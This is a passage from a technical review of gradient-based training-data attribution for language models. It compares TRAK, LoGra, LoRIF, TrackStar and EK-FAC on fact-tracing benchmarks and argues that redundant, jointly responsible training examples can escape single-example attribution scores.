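Cosine can also push very short texts up the ranking. For example, a page might contain a sentence about Everest and 99 unrelated sentences, all with gradients of length 1 at right angles to each other. If only the Everest sentence affects the query, and a text's gradient is the sum over its tokens, the page has the same dot product with the query as the Everest sentence alone. But the page's gradient is ten times as long, so its cosine is a tenth as large. If the gradient is an average instead, the lone sentence's dot product is already 100 times the page's, and cosine reduces this ratio to 10. A worked solution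 in the middle of a long textbook chapter would be at the same disadvantage.

### Compressing the gradients

Whichever score they use, researchers studying many queries need to compute the training gradients once and store them. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) put one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model at 32 GB, so the gradients for even a thousand examples would fill 32 TB.

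Random projection shrinks each gradient to a short list of numbers. Each number is a weighted sum of all the gradient's entries, with weights drawn at random once and reused for every example. A result by Johnson and Lindenstrauss implies that, with high probability, dot products between the short lists are close to those between the full gradients. A list of 4,096 numbers takes up about 16 KB, compared with 32 GB for the full gradient.

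Projection adds noise to the cosines. If two gradients are at right angles, their true cosine is 0, but after projection to k numbers it is typically within about 1/√k of 0, which is 0.016 when k is 4,096. This error hardly matters for an example whose true cosine is 0.5, but it could hide thousands of examples with true cosines of 0.005. That is roughly the pattern we would expect if an ability depends slightly on many documents.

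The random weights also take up too much memory. Choe and colleagues calculate that projecting the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would require a 128 TB matrix. Their method, LoGra, compresses each layer's inputs and output gradients separately and then multiplies the compressed versions, so it never builds the full gradient. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, reducing each side to 64 numbers gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers and takes 320,000 weights instead of about 16 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices shrink from 128 TB to about 1 GB.

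*LoRIF* describes a further compression, which approximates the 64 × 64 block by one column multiplied by one row and so stores 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The approximation is crude, and in the feed-forward layers of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it captured only 31% of the squared size of the projected gradients. But the space it saves allows a much larger projection, which in the experiments usually improved the scores more than storing each block accurately.

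### Putting curvature back

Compressing the gradients makes their curvature matrix small enough to invert. Several methods therefore include the inverse curvature factor that the plain dot product leaves out. They differ mainly in how they compress the gradients and which matrix they use for this correction.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, start by replacing the network with a straight-line approximation around its final parameters. This turns a classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients, and statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of removing one example from a logistic regression. TRAK then projects the gradients at random and applies a simplified version of the formula:

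score(z) = φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z) × (1 − p)

Here φ is the projected gradient of the model's output, Φ stacks these gradients for all training examples, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer for z. The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and is large in directions where many training examples have strong gradients. The last factor gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well.

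TRAK then averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, because a single training run has quirks that don't come from any training example. Next, it shrinks all the scores towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. Park and colleagues justify this with earlier evidence that a neural network's prediction usually depends on only a few training examples. If reasoning instead depends slightly on very many examples, this step would discard the small scores that show it.

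LoGra needs only one trained model and builds a separate damped Gauss-Newton matrix for each layer from the projected gradients. Choe and colleagues justify the projection by comparing it with damping. Under their assumptions, damping multiplies each direction's contribution to the score by c/(c + λ), where c is the curvature in that direction. They argue that a projection can drop the directions with the lowest curvature because damping already suppresses them. This supports a version of LoGra that keeps the directions with the highest curvature, but it is a weaker argument for random projection, which doesn't select directions by curvature. With Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion-token dataset, LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC.

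Chang and colleagues used TrackStar in the fact-tracing experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model. TrackStar compresses gradients in the same two-sided way as LoGra, but changes the curvature matrix and the normalisation to trace facts better. LoRIF keeps only the strongest directions of the curvature matrix. If it kept none, its score would be the plain dot product.

The table compares these methods with EK-FAC. The figures come from *LoRIF*, which tested most of them on GPT2-small with 232,585 training passages and 487 queries. The times are for scoring all 487 queries once any stored gradients are ready. The accuracy column gives Park and colleagues' linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, the researchers retrained the model on 100 random halves of the data and predicted each result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that half. They then measured the rank correlation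 between predictions and results, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | What it stores | Curvature it uses | What it costs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | One projected gradient per example (575 GiB) | None | One gradient pass over the data, then 210 seconds | 0.058 |
| TracIn | Model checkpoints, and optionally gradients at each | None | One gradient pass per checkpoint | Not tested |
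| TRAK | Projected gradients from each of several models | One matrix built from all the projected gradients | Training several models, plus a gradient pass for each | Not tested |
| TrackStar | One projected gradient per example (575 GiB) | Gauss-Newton matrix for each layer, adjusted for tracing facts | One gradient pass, then 241 seconds | 0.262 |
| LoGra | One projected gradient per example (575 GiB) | Damped Gauss-Newton matrix for each layer | One gradient pass, then 211 seconds | 0.312 |
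| LoRIF | Thin factors of each projected gradient (511 GiB) | Strongest directions of the Gauss-Newton matrix for each layer | One gradient pass, then 287 seconds | 0.343 |
| EK-FAC | Curvature statistics only (2 GiB) | EK-FAC | Recalculating gradients for each batch of queries, 20 hours | 0.394 |

The dot product and LoGra used equally compressed gradients here, so the rise from 0.058 to 0.312 must come from the curvature matrix. Park and colleagues saw a similar gap in a retraining test on a model that matches images with captions. Removing the 400 training examples that TRAK ranked highest for a caption lowered the similarity between image and caption by 0.36, while removing TracIn's top 400 lowered it by at most 0.11.

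These results seem to contradict Wei and colleagues, who found that scores without a Hessian, at their best, matched the effects of further training more closely than influence functions did. The results probably differ because the two tests measure different things. The dot product predicts the effect of one small training step, and Wei and colleagues found that it became less accurate as further training continued. Retraining on half the data gives the other examples time to counteract an example's effect, which the curvature matrix is meant to represent.

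### How accurate the compressed scores are

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) derives how much error each part of TRAK adds, compared with removing an example and refitting the model. The formula borrowed from logistic regression adds negligible error. The linear approximation of the network can add an error as large as the influence itself, so TRAK's exact ranking of the training examples is unreliable.

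TRAK can still distinguish strong influences from weak ones. Tong and colleagues compare a training example identical to the query with one unrelated to it. The identical example has a much larger true influence, and the linear approximation preserves this gap, but projection narrows it. Reducing d parameters to k numbers multiplies the identical example's score by about k/d and the scores of unrelated examples by about √(k/d). If the projection keeps 1% of the dimensions, the first score becomes 100 times smaller and the others 10 times smaller, so the ratio between them shrinks tenfold.

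Tong and colleagues tested this on a simulated classifier with 200 parameters. They divided the influence of the weaker identical examples (the 5th percentile) by that of the stronger unrelated ones (the 95th percentile). The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.11 after projection to half the dimensions. After projection to a tenth of the dimensions it fell to 0.42, which means that many unrelated examples outscored identical ones.

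Projections for language models are far more severe. In the OLMo-3-7B experiments, LoGra kept one dimension in 16,384. The main theorems don't cover this case, because they assume fewer parameters than training examples and no damping. But the experiments also suggest that small projections lose useful information. When LoRIF kept one dimension in 256 instead of one in 16,384, an extra training step on its top eight examples raised the probability of the model's answer by 0.99%, compared with 0.50% for the smaller projection.

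The theory should be most worrying for examples that are only loosely related to the query. Tong and colleagues find that an example's influence is proportional to its correlation with the query, so TRAK can pick out related examples only when that correlation is strong enough. A page that states the height of Everest is close to an ideal case for a query about that height. But if the query is an arithmetic problem, a worked sum with different numbers shares only the method and may be too weakly correlated to stand out.

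The most direct check on these methods is LoRIF's leave-one-out experiment, which took 2,550 training runs. The researchers picked 50 passages at random from a small training set of 1,024 and removed them one at a time, repeating the process with 50 seeds. Runs with the same seed had the same starting parameters and data order, so they differed only in the missing passage. For each of 487 queries, the researchers averaged the change in loss over the seeds, then compared how the 50 passages ranked by that change with how they ranked by attribution score. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra.

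So the scores do contain information about individual passages, including ones that no method had singled out as important. But 0.4 is too low to trust the exact order, and the test favoured the scores by averaging each passage's score over 50 trained models, whereas someone who studies a released model usually has just one. However, some noise must remain in the measured effects even after averaging, which would make the scores look worse than they are.

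Both methods were better at picking out useful groups of passages. In a separate test with the full training set and ten queries, removing the top-ranked quarter of the passages raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, by 13.1 with LoRIF's ranking and 12.7 with LoGra's. Removing the bottom-ranked quarter lowered it by more than 4 with either ranking, even though the model trained on less data.

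No experiment in *LoRIF* used the full pretraining data of a large model, although the search for the sources of reasoning mostly concerns pretraining data. For OLMo-3-7B, the researchers scored 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, and the gradient pass took about 68 hours on one H200 processor. At that rate, the 3.1 billion pretraining documents of the earlier OLMo 2 model would take nearly 11 years. Using more processors would shorten that time but not reduce the total computation.

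### One example at a time

Apart from TracIn's sum over checkpoints and TRAK's averaging and thresholding, all these scores have the same form:

score(z) = φ(query)ᵀ M φ(z)

Here φ compresses or normalises a gradient, and M is the correction matrix, which is the identity for the plain dot product. Training examples other than z affect the score only through the trained model and, in methods that use curvature, through M.

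Gradient-similarity methods score each training example separately against the query. They don't test whether another example could take its place or whether it helps only in combination with others. The matrix M lowers an example's score when many other examples have gradients in the same direction. But M stays the same whether one or all of those examples are removed, and a group's predicted effect is the sum of its members' scores.

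## How well the methods trace memorised facts

People often assume that gradient-based methods can trace memorised facts, even if they struggle with reasoning. Facts are easier to check than reasoning because some sentences state them plainly. If a model knows that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, researchers can look for training sentences that say so, then see how highly an attribution method ranks them.

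Gradient-based methods are good at finding training sentences that state a fact when the model has just learned unfamiliar facts by fine-tuning. They do much less well on pretraining data, where plain text search beats them. However, a sentence that states a fact didn't necessarily teach it to the model, so a low rank doesn't prove that the method's scores are wrong.

### Searching for the sentences that state a fact

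In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution methods could find the training sentences that express a given fact. To make sure they knew where the model had learned its facts, they fine-tuned mT5-base, a language model that fills in blanks, on about 1.6 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences. They then tested the methods only on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

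The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score over all queries. A query scores 1 if its highest-ranked correct sentence comes first in the ranking, 1/2 if it comes second, and 1/10 if it comes tenth.

BM25, a text search that uses no information about the model, scored 0.78. TracIn scored 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.62 with checkpoints from pretraining. BM25 placed about 61% of all correct sentences in the top ten and TracIn placed 56% to 58%, a smaller gap.

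The comparison even favoured TracIn. To save computation, Akyürek and colleagues ranked only a shortlist for each query. It contained all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, and 200 random examples, half of which had the same answer as the query. A full search would have included far more wrong sentences, so TracIn's true score can only be lower. BM25's score was exact, because the shortlist included everything it ranked highly.

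Akyürek and colleagues suggest several reasons for TracIn's poor results. Real sentences about a fact tend to share words with the query, which helps BM25. The model had also read Wikipedia during pretraining, so it may have nearly learned some answers before fine-tuning began. The gradients for those answers would be tiny and reveal little about their source, a problem known as saturation. The influence on a fact could also be spread over many similar sentences, leaving only a weak signal from each, a concern that people also raise about reasoning.

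To remove these complications, they invented 50,000 facts about entities with names like "entity-997". In the training data, this entity could also appear as "997-entity" or with its number in Roman numerals, which made word matching harder. On these facts, 99.5% of TracIn's top ten examples were correct, compared with 52% of BM25's. TracIn again had the advantage of a shortlist, but the result is still strong, and it shows that gradients can identify the source of a fact when the fact is new to the model and has no other source.

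Chang and colleagues pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and used 5,415 facts as queries. TrackStar, their gradient-based method, scored every passage for every query. Another language model judged which passages stated the fact. A manual check of that model's judgements found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives.

The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. Gecko is a text-search model that compares meanings instead of counting shared words. The last column shows the average rise after one extra training step on one of the method's top ten passages.

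| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |

For about half of the queries, TrackStar found a passage that states the fact, which is impressive in a search of 365 million passages. But BM25 found one for far more queries, with much less computation. The dot product failed almost completely, often because it ranked long, irrelevant passages with large gradients at the top.

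Chang and colleagues also showed that a method can score much higher when it searches only a small set of candidates. When they tested TRAK with 300 wrong sentences per query, as earlier studies had done, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. When they tested it on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the score fell to 0.001. They attribute the drop mostly to details of TRAK that suit classifiers better than language models, and to its lack of normalisation. Success on a small set of candidates is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on pretraining data.

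### What ranks highest instead

The order reverses in the last column of the table, where one training step on TrackStar's top passages raised the probability of the right answer about two and a half times as much as a step on BM25's. Chang and colleagues had found a gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer with single sentences, so the same gap also appears in pretraining data.

Chang and colleagues examined the ten passages TrackStar ranked highest for each fact. For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact. About another 40% at least partly matched the name of one of the entities. Over all facts, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name. Such passages could make the answer more likely without providing evidence for it.

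For rarer facts, partial matches were more common. For example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may have learned nothing about the person and be guessing a nationality from the name. If so, the passage may well have influenced the answer even though it contains no information about Shumye.

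Other results look like plain mistakes. For the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics. Some high-ranking passages repeated the answer many times. When the model wrongly gave "English" as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages consisted mostly of website notices that entries were available in English. Chang and colleagues suspect that weakly relevant statements can add up to a high score when a passage repeats them, because the gradient covers the whole passage.

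The share of top passages that stated the fact fell for the most common facts, those whose entities appeared together at least 10,000 times. Some of these queries were badly formed, such as one asking which country "City" is in. Chang and colleagues also suspect saturation, because a model learns very common facts early and may have almost no gradient left for them by the end of training.

TrackStar also gave higher ranks to passages that state the fact as models became larger and trained on more text. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that more capable models rely more on text that contains the fact. If this trend continues, results from small models may understate how often the top-ranked passages for a modern model would state the fact.

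The one-step test favours gradient-based methods because their scores approximate the effect of one training step. *DATE-LM* includes a stricter test, which involves retraining the model, on a small version of Akyürek and colleagues' Wikipedia data with 6,708 training examples. One of the methods tested is LESS, which compares gradients by cosine similarity after adjusting them for the Adam optimiser. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, BM25's top 50 contained 87% of the examples that stated each fact, while LESS's top 50 contained only 4%. Yet when researchers removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the model, its accuracy was lower without LESS's top ten (29%) than without BM25's (39%). Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

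This agrees with the one-step results, but the effect is surprisingly large for a method that found so few of the examples that state the facts. *DATE-LM* reports no result for removing ten random examples, so some of the lost answers may be due to randomness in retraining.

### Why gradients win on DATE-LM

Gradient-based methods do much better on *DATE-LM*'s main test of factual attribution. The training data for this test contains 20 errors that replace Italy with Canada, such as the claim that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. The queries are held-out questions that the fine-tuned model gets wrong in the same way, for instance by answering that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada. The attribution method has to find the training examples with the matching error.

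With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient cosine had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for BM25. Its top 50 contained 63% of the relevant examples, compared with 31% for BM25. In the retraining test, 1% of the model's answers to the queries still had the error after researchers removed the examples selected by gradient cosine, compared with 27% after they removed those selected by BM25.

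The plain dot product of gradients did poorly. Its mean reciprocal rank was only 0.30 on this model, and removing the examples it selected still left the error in 33% of the answers. A baseline that compares the model's internal representations of two texts, without using gradients, ranked the evidence almost as well as gradient cosine, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.965.

The design removes much of the difficulty of tracing facts to pretraining data. The methods search only 5,473 training examples, compared with 365 million in C4. The errors are also new to the model, which gave the swapped answer to only 2% of the held-out questions without the corrupted examples and 44% with them. It therefore has few other sources for these answers, and saturation is less of a problem.

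The examples and queries also have the same form, a short unfinished sentence with an answer of a word or two, which can matter a great deal for gradients. *FASTTRACK* (2024), which takes a different approach to fact tracing, left TracIn out of one of its experiments because gradient similarity is only meaningful when queries and training examples are built the same way. Web pages rarely look like questions with short answers.

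*DATE-LM* deliberately makes word matching harder. For example, a statement about cheese and a question about where a businessman died share little except the wrong answer. This is a reasonable test of whether a method can do more than match words, but real texts about a fact often use the same words. On the Wikipedia data, where the texts share words, BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.85, while gradient cosine had only 0.47 with the same Llama model.

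The false answers aren't really memorised facts either, because no training example gives Canada as the place where Pietro Ferrero died. The model learned to write "Canada" for "Italy" from many examples, and the figures in *DATE-LM* imply an average of about 60 for each error. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that gradients can trace a simple pattern repeated across a few dozen examples than that they can trace a fact to the sentence that states it.

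### Training models with and without the evidence

Even when a top-ranked sentence states the fact, the model might have learned it elsewhere. Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this by training pairs of models, one on the full data and the other on the same data without the sentences that had a particular property, such as containing a certain fact or point of grammar. The researchers then analysed only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences were most likely responsible for the full model's correct answers.

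The models were small, with 125 million or 356 million parameters, and were trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared three gradient-based methods. GradSim takes the cosine between compressed gradients, while TrackStar and K-FAC also correct for curvature. Each method ranked a sample of about 5 million training sentences, and the researchers counted how many of the top ten came from the relevant set.

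Every query came with a wrong alternative, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Instead of ranking sentences by their score for the correct version alone, Sindlinger and colleagues mainly used the difference:

contrast(z) = score(z, correct version) − score(z, wrong version)

This cancels much of the influence from sentences that are just about boys or getting hurt. The remaining influence should mostly concern the choice between "himself" and "herself".

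They tested four grammatical phenomena:

- Reflexives have to match the noun they refer to, as in "The boy hurt himself".
- Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative context. "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, but "I'm playing anymore" isn't.
- Some quantifiers can follow "there are" and others can't. "There are few cars" is correct, but "There are all cars" isn't.
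- Question words such as "which" have to stay with their noun, as in "Which girls ran?" rather than "Which ran girls?"

These are the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The accuracy columns show how often a model preferred the correct sentence, and guessing would give 50%. The last three columns show the percentage of each method's top ten that contained the phenomenon.

| Phenomenon | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
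|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question words | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four, but its results ranged from 30% to 86%. Part of this variation may come from imperfect filtering of the data. In a manual check of the question-word filter, only 62% of the sentences it removed were correct matches, and it missed 38% of those it should have removed. The figure for negative polarity items is based on only 33 queries.

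BM25 matched the best gradient-based method on question words, did worse on quantifiers and negative polarity items, and scored 100% on reflexives. Reflexives were easy for BM25 because the two versions of a query differ only in the reflexive, so taking the difference in BM25 scores amounts to searching for "himself". The filter had also selected the relevant sentences by searching for such words.

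Most of K-FAC's top sentences that counted as misses, because they lacked the grammatical phenomenon in the query, were still partly related to it, so they aren't necessarily errors. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. The hits tended to match the query very closely. For reflexives, 96% of hits contained the same reflexive as the query, so there is little sign that the scores picked up a general rule covering "himself", "herself" and "themselves".

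For reflexives and negative polarity items, contrasting the correct sentence with a matched wrong one worked much better than ranking by the correct sentence alone. Someone investigating a real model often won't have a matched wrong answer, so an ordinary search may do worse.

### Facts that survive without their sentences

For world facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used BEAR, a benchmark of 7,731 multiple-choice facts. A model got credit for a fact only if it ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings. They trained one model on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and another on Wikipedia. They analysed only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together in at least ten training sentences.

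For each fact that a model had learned, the researchers removed every sentence that named both of its entities. They also removed sentences that named only one, if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. This removed 0.6% of the sentences in Common Corpus and 1.2% of those in Wikipedia. They then trained new models on the remaining text.

Accuracy fell by only 3.7 percentage points for Common Corpus, from 18.8% to 15.1%, and by 3.2 points for Wikipedia, from 20.5% to 17.3%. But these are net changes, and they hide larger movements in both directions:

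| Training data | Facts tested | Known by the full model | Of these, lost after filtering | Newly correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 601 | 113 | 52 | 30 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 659 | 261 | 158 |

The filtered models lost 46% of the facts that the full model had known from Common Corpus and 40% of those from Wikipedia, so the removed sentences mattered for many facts. But more than half of the known facts survived, even though the filter had removed every sentence in which it found both entities. A model may therefore learn even a simple fact from evidence scattered through the training data. It could link Warsaw to Poland using sentences about Polish politics or football clubs that never mention both, or it could guess the answer from related facts.

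Some facts may also have survived because the filter was incomplete. It may have missed unusual names for an entity, and it kept most sentences that mention only one very common entity, such as France. Some answers may have changed by chance, because the researchers trained only one model on each dataset and put the data in a different order for the filtered version. They think many of the newly correct answers came from removing text that favoured wrong answers. For example, deleting sentences about Warsaw can make the model less likely to name it as the Czech capital, so it picks Prague. The survival of so many facts still suggests that the evidence is scattered, but it doesn't measure exactly how scattered it is.

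For the facts that disappeared after filtering, at best only 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities with the Common Corpus model, and 26% with the Wikipedia model. These facts ought to be the easiest to trace, because the removed sentences seem to have been necessary. TrackStar did best on these facts, with K-FAC close behind and GradSim last.

For K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. About 22% were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the fragments on normalisation, which favours very short texts. Some other sentences expressed the right relation but for the wrong entity, such as the capital of a different country.

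These figures probably make the methods look worse than they are. A sentence had to name both entities to count as a hit, but for less common entities the filter had also removed sentences that named just one. Retraining showed only the combined effect of removing both types, so some of the misses may have helped to teach the fact. However, a sentence can name both entities without saying how they are related, so not every hit states the fact.

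The gradient-based methods beat BM25 on facts in this experiment, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues. Much of the discrepancy comes from ranking sentences by the difference between their scores for a correct and an incorrect version of each fact. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so subtracting their BM25 scores cancels "Paris" and leaves a search for "France". BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct version alone, as an ordinary search would. Their result is therefore not a reason to expect gradients to beat text search at finding the statement of a fact.

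### How much success on facts there is

Gradient-based scores help trace facts to training data, and they can be very accurate for unfamiliar facts that a model learned by fine-tuning. They work less well on pretraining data than is usually claimed. The top-ranked passages are more relevant than chance would produce, but many don't state the fact. Ruis and colleagues had similar difficulty with larger models, where documents supporting the answer appeared in the top 500 for only 30% to 55% of factual queries.

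How serious this is depends on the purpose. Text search is the better tool for checking or citing a fact. For finding out what shaped the model's answer, a passage about another man called Alemayehu may be a better result than an encyclopedia entry that barely changed the model. The one-step and retraining tests suggest that at least some of these odd-looking passages did influence the model. They don't show how many did, so a top-ranked passage that looks irrelevant could be a real influence or an error in the ranking.

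This also weakens the contrast between facts and reasoning. If a model can still produce a fact after the sentences that state it are removed from its training data, then having many dispensable sources isn't unique to reasoning. A method may do poorly on reasoning because of a problem it also has with common facts, though the problem may be worse for reasoning.

None of these experiments directly tests the more severe form. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose properties they expected specific sentences to carry, and left out abilities that emerge from interactions among many examples. They found that such interactions seemed to matter even for the facts and grammar they chose, and left for future work the abilities that depend more heavily on interactions. Moderate success on "himself" and "Warsaw" is therefore weak evidence about whether the same scores can find the text from which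 a model learned to solve equations.

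## The argument that jointly responsible examples escape

The argument that gradient-based attribution can miss the training data behind a reasoning ability has four premises:

1. A model learns a reasoning ability from many related examples, and none of them is necessary.
2. Gradient-based methods score training examples one at a time, and score a group by adding up its members' scores.
3. When examples are related in this way, each one's score is small, and the sum misstates the group effect.
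4. Analysts read only the top of the ranking.

If all four premises are true, attribution can miss the data behind reasoning, but it won't necessarily. It misses a low-scoring example only if enough other examples score higher.

### Where the premises come from

Several papers make parts of this argument, mostly about classifiers or about choosing training data. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) come closest to stating it generally in *Integrated Influence*. They object that leave-one-out methods overlook "collective influence", and illustrate this with a curve that passes through a set of training points. Three neighbouring points together support the curve's prediction at a nearby test point. Removing one of the three leaves the curve unchanged, so that point gets no credit. They explain that leaving out an example removes only the information unique to it, while the information it shares with others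 stays in the data.

Each point's score of zero is still correct, because removing that point alone would change nothing. But the three zeros don't show that the points are unimportant together.

Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026), in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, call the same problem "redundancy bias". They describe a classifier trained on eight points, in clusters of three, two, two and one. The classifier fails on a cluster only if it loses all of that cluster's training points, so only the single point in the smallest cluster has a leave-one-out effect above zero.

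Premise 2 is the least controversial. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that influence functions score a group by adding up its members' scores because they use a linear approximation, and that the group's real effect needn't equal that sum. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) notes that gradient-based methods implicitly assume additivity, as do methods that compare a model's internal representations. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) adds that ranking examples and picking the top ones ignores any interactions between them.

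Only premise 1 is about reasoning. It matches what Ruis and colleagues would expect of a model that has learned a general method, but it conflicts with a common working assumption. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) use "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief that specific behaviours come from a specific set of training examples, and point out that this belief implicitly assumes the set is small compared with the whole corpus.

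Dagli and colleagues build this assumption into their method, which calculates each example's score from measurements on subsets of the data. Their largest experiment used 1,000 measurements for about 11.4 million examples, which they argue is enough if only around 50 examples matter for a given prediction. That is a stricter requirement than the number of examples being small compared with the corpus. If a model learned algebra from 100,000 web pages, those pages would be about 0.003% of a corpus of 3.1 billion documents, but far more than 50.

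Some AI safety researchers have complained that attribution methods often miss some of the training examples relevant to a prediction. They are talking about predictions in general, and they don't say the methods miss examples because responsibility is shared among them. The same researchers suggest using influence functions to find the examples that teach models to reason.

### Nine copies of one example

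The toy model with a single parameter t shows how redundancy affects the scores. With one training example it minimised ½t² + ½(t − 1)², and the example's influence score was 0.25. With nine identical examples, the expression becomes

½t² + 9 × ½(t − 1)²

The best fit is now t = 0.9. There, the gradient of each example's loss is −0.1, and the second derivative of the whole expression is 10. Each example's score is therefore −1 × 1/10 × (−0.1) = 0.01, which is 1/25 of the lone example's score. The gradient is a fifth as large because the model fits the examples better, and the second derivative is five times as large because nine examples contribute to it instead of one.

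Removing one of the nine examples lowers t from 0.9 to 0.889. The true leave-one-out effect is 0.011, so a score of 0.01 is nearly right. But removing all nine lowers t from 0.9 to 0, and the nine scores add up to only 0.09, a tenth of the true effect.

The error grows with the number of copies:

| Copies | Fit | Score of each | Effect of removing one | Sum of scores | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
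| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The last two columns show that the larger a group's effect, the smaller its summed score. Ranking the groups by summed score would therefore put them in exactly the wrong order, and multiplying every sum by a constant wouldn't fix that.

Removing the nine copies one after another changes t little at first. It is still 0.857 after three removals and 0.5 after eight. Removing the last copy, whichever it is, accounts for more than half of the group effect. A retraining test that removes a few of the top-ranked examples could therefore make the whole group look unimportant.

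The error reverses if the scores are for adding examples instead of removing them. With no examples, t is 0 and the second derivative is 1, so a new example has a score of 1. The predicted effect of adding nine is therefore 9, but the true effect is 0.9. Heo and colleagues describe the same reversal, in which sums overestimate the effect of adding similar examples and underestimate the effect of removing them.

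Attribution usually starts from the finished model, where redundant examples score lowest. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned it. If the nine copies were added one at a time and t were refitted after each, the first would raise t by 0.5 and the ninth by 0.011, yet all nine have the same score in the finished model.

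Gradient-similarity methods behave differently here. The plain dot product gives each of the nine copies a score of 0.1, and these add up to 0.9, exactly the group effect. This match is a coincidence of the units, because the dot product treats the curvature as 1, which is also the curvature that remains when all the copies are removed. If the fixed term were t² instead of ½t², the dot products would add up to twice the group effect. Cosine similarity gives every copy a score of 1 however many there are, because it doesn't depend on the gradient's length. Premise 3 therefore describes influence functions best and needs separate support for each of the other methods.

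Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse a more extreme case, in which any one example teaches as much as its whole group. If every group has at least two members, all the leave-one-out effects are exactly zero. They conclude that an example's value depends on which other examples are present.

### From a small score to an unseen example

An analyst who ranked the nine copies would see all of them tied for first place, because there is nothing else to rank. They would be hidden only if the data also contained something that scored higher.

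Suppose the behaviour is t + 0.1s, where the model learns s from a single separate example, as in the original toy model. That example scores 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so it ranks above all nine copies, which still score 0.01 each. An analyst who read only the top result would learn about s but not t, even though removing the s example would lower the behaviour by only 0.05, compared with 0.9 for removing the nine copies.

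Something similar could happen with a real reasoning query. A model's solution to an arithmetic problem might include an unusual phrase learned from one web page. That page could outrank thousands of pages that taught the model arithmetic, even though the phrase has little to do with getting the right answer.

Heo and colleagues also note that the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another, so a list of the top ones is repetitive and can leave out other relevant examples. If an ability draws on ten kinds of text and one kind scores slightly higher than the rest, the top ten may all be of that kind. Even without such a bias, a short list tends to miss some kinds. In Bai and Zhi's model, if every example has the same score, ten random picks from ten large groups of equal size cover only about 6.5 groups on average.

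Yu and colleagues found that redundancy can push relevant documents down the ranking, but that single-example scores can sometimes recover them. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 50 invented functions, each of which returns a constant, and varied the number of documents about each function. They measured the share of a function's N documents that appeared in the top N results. As N rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC.

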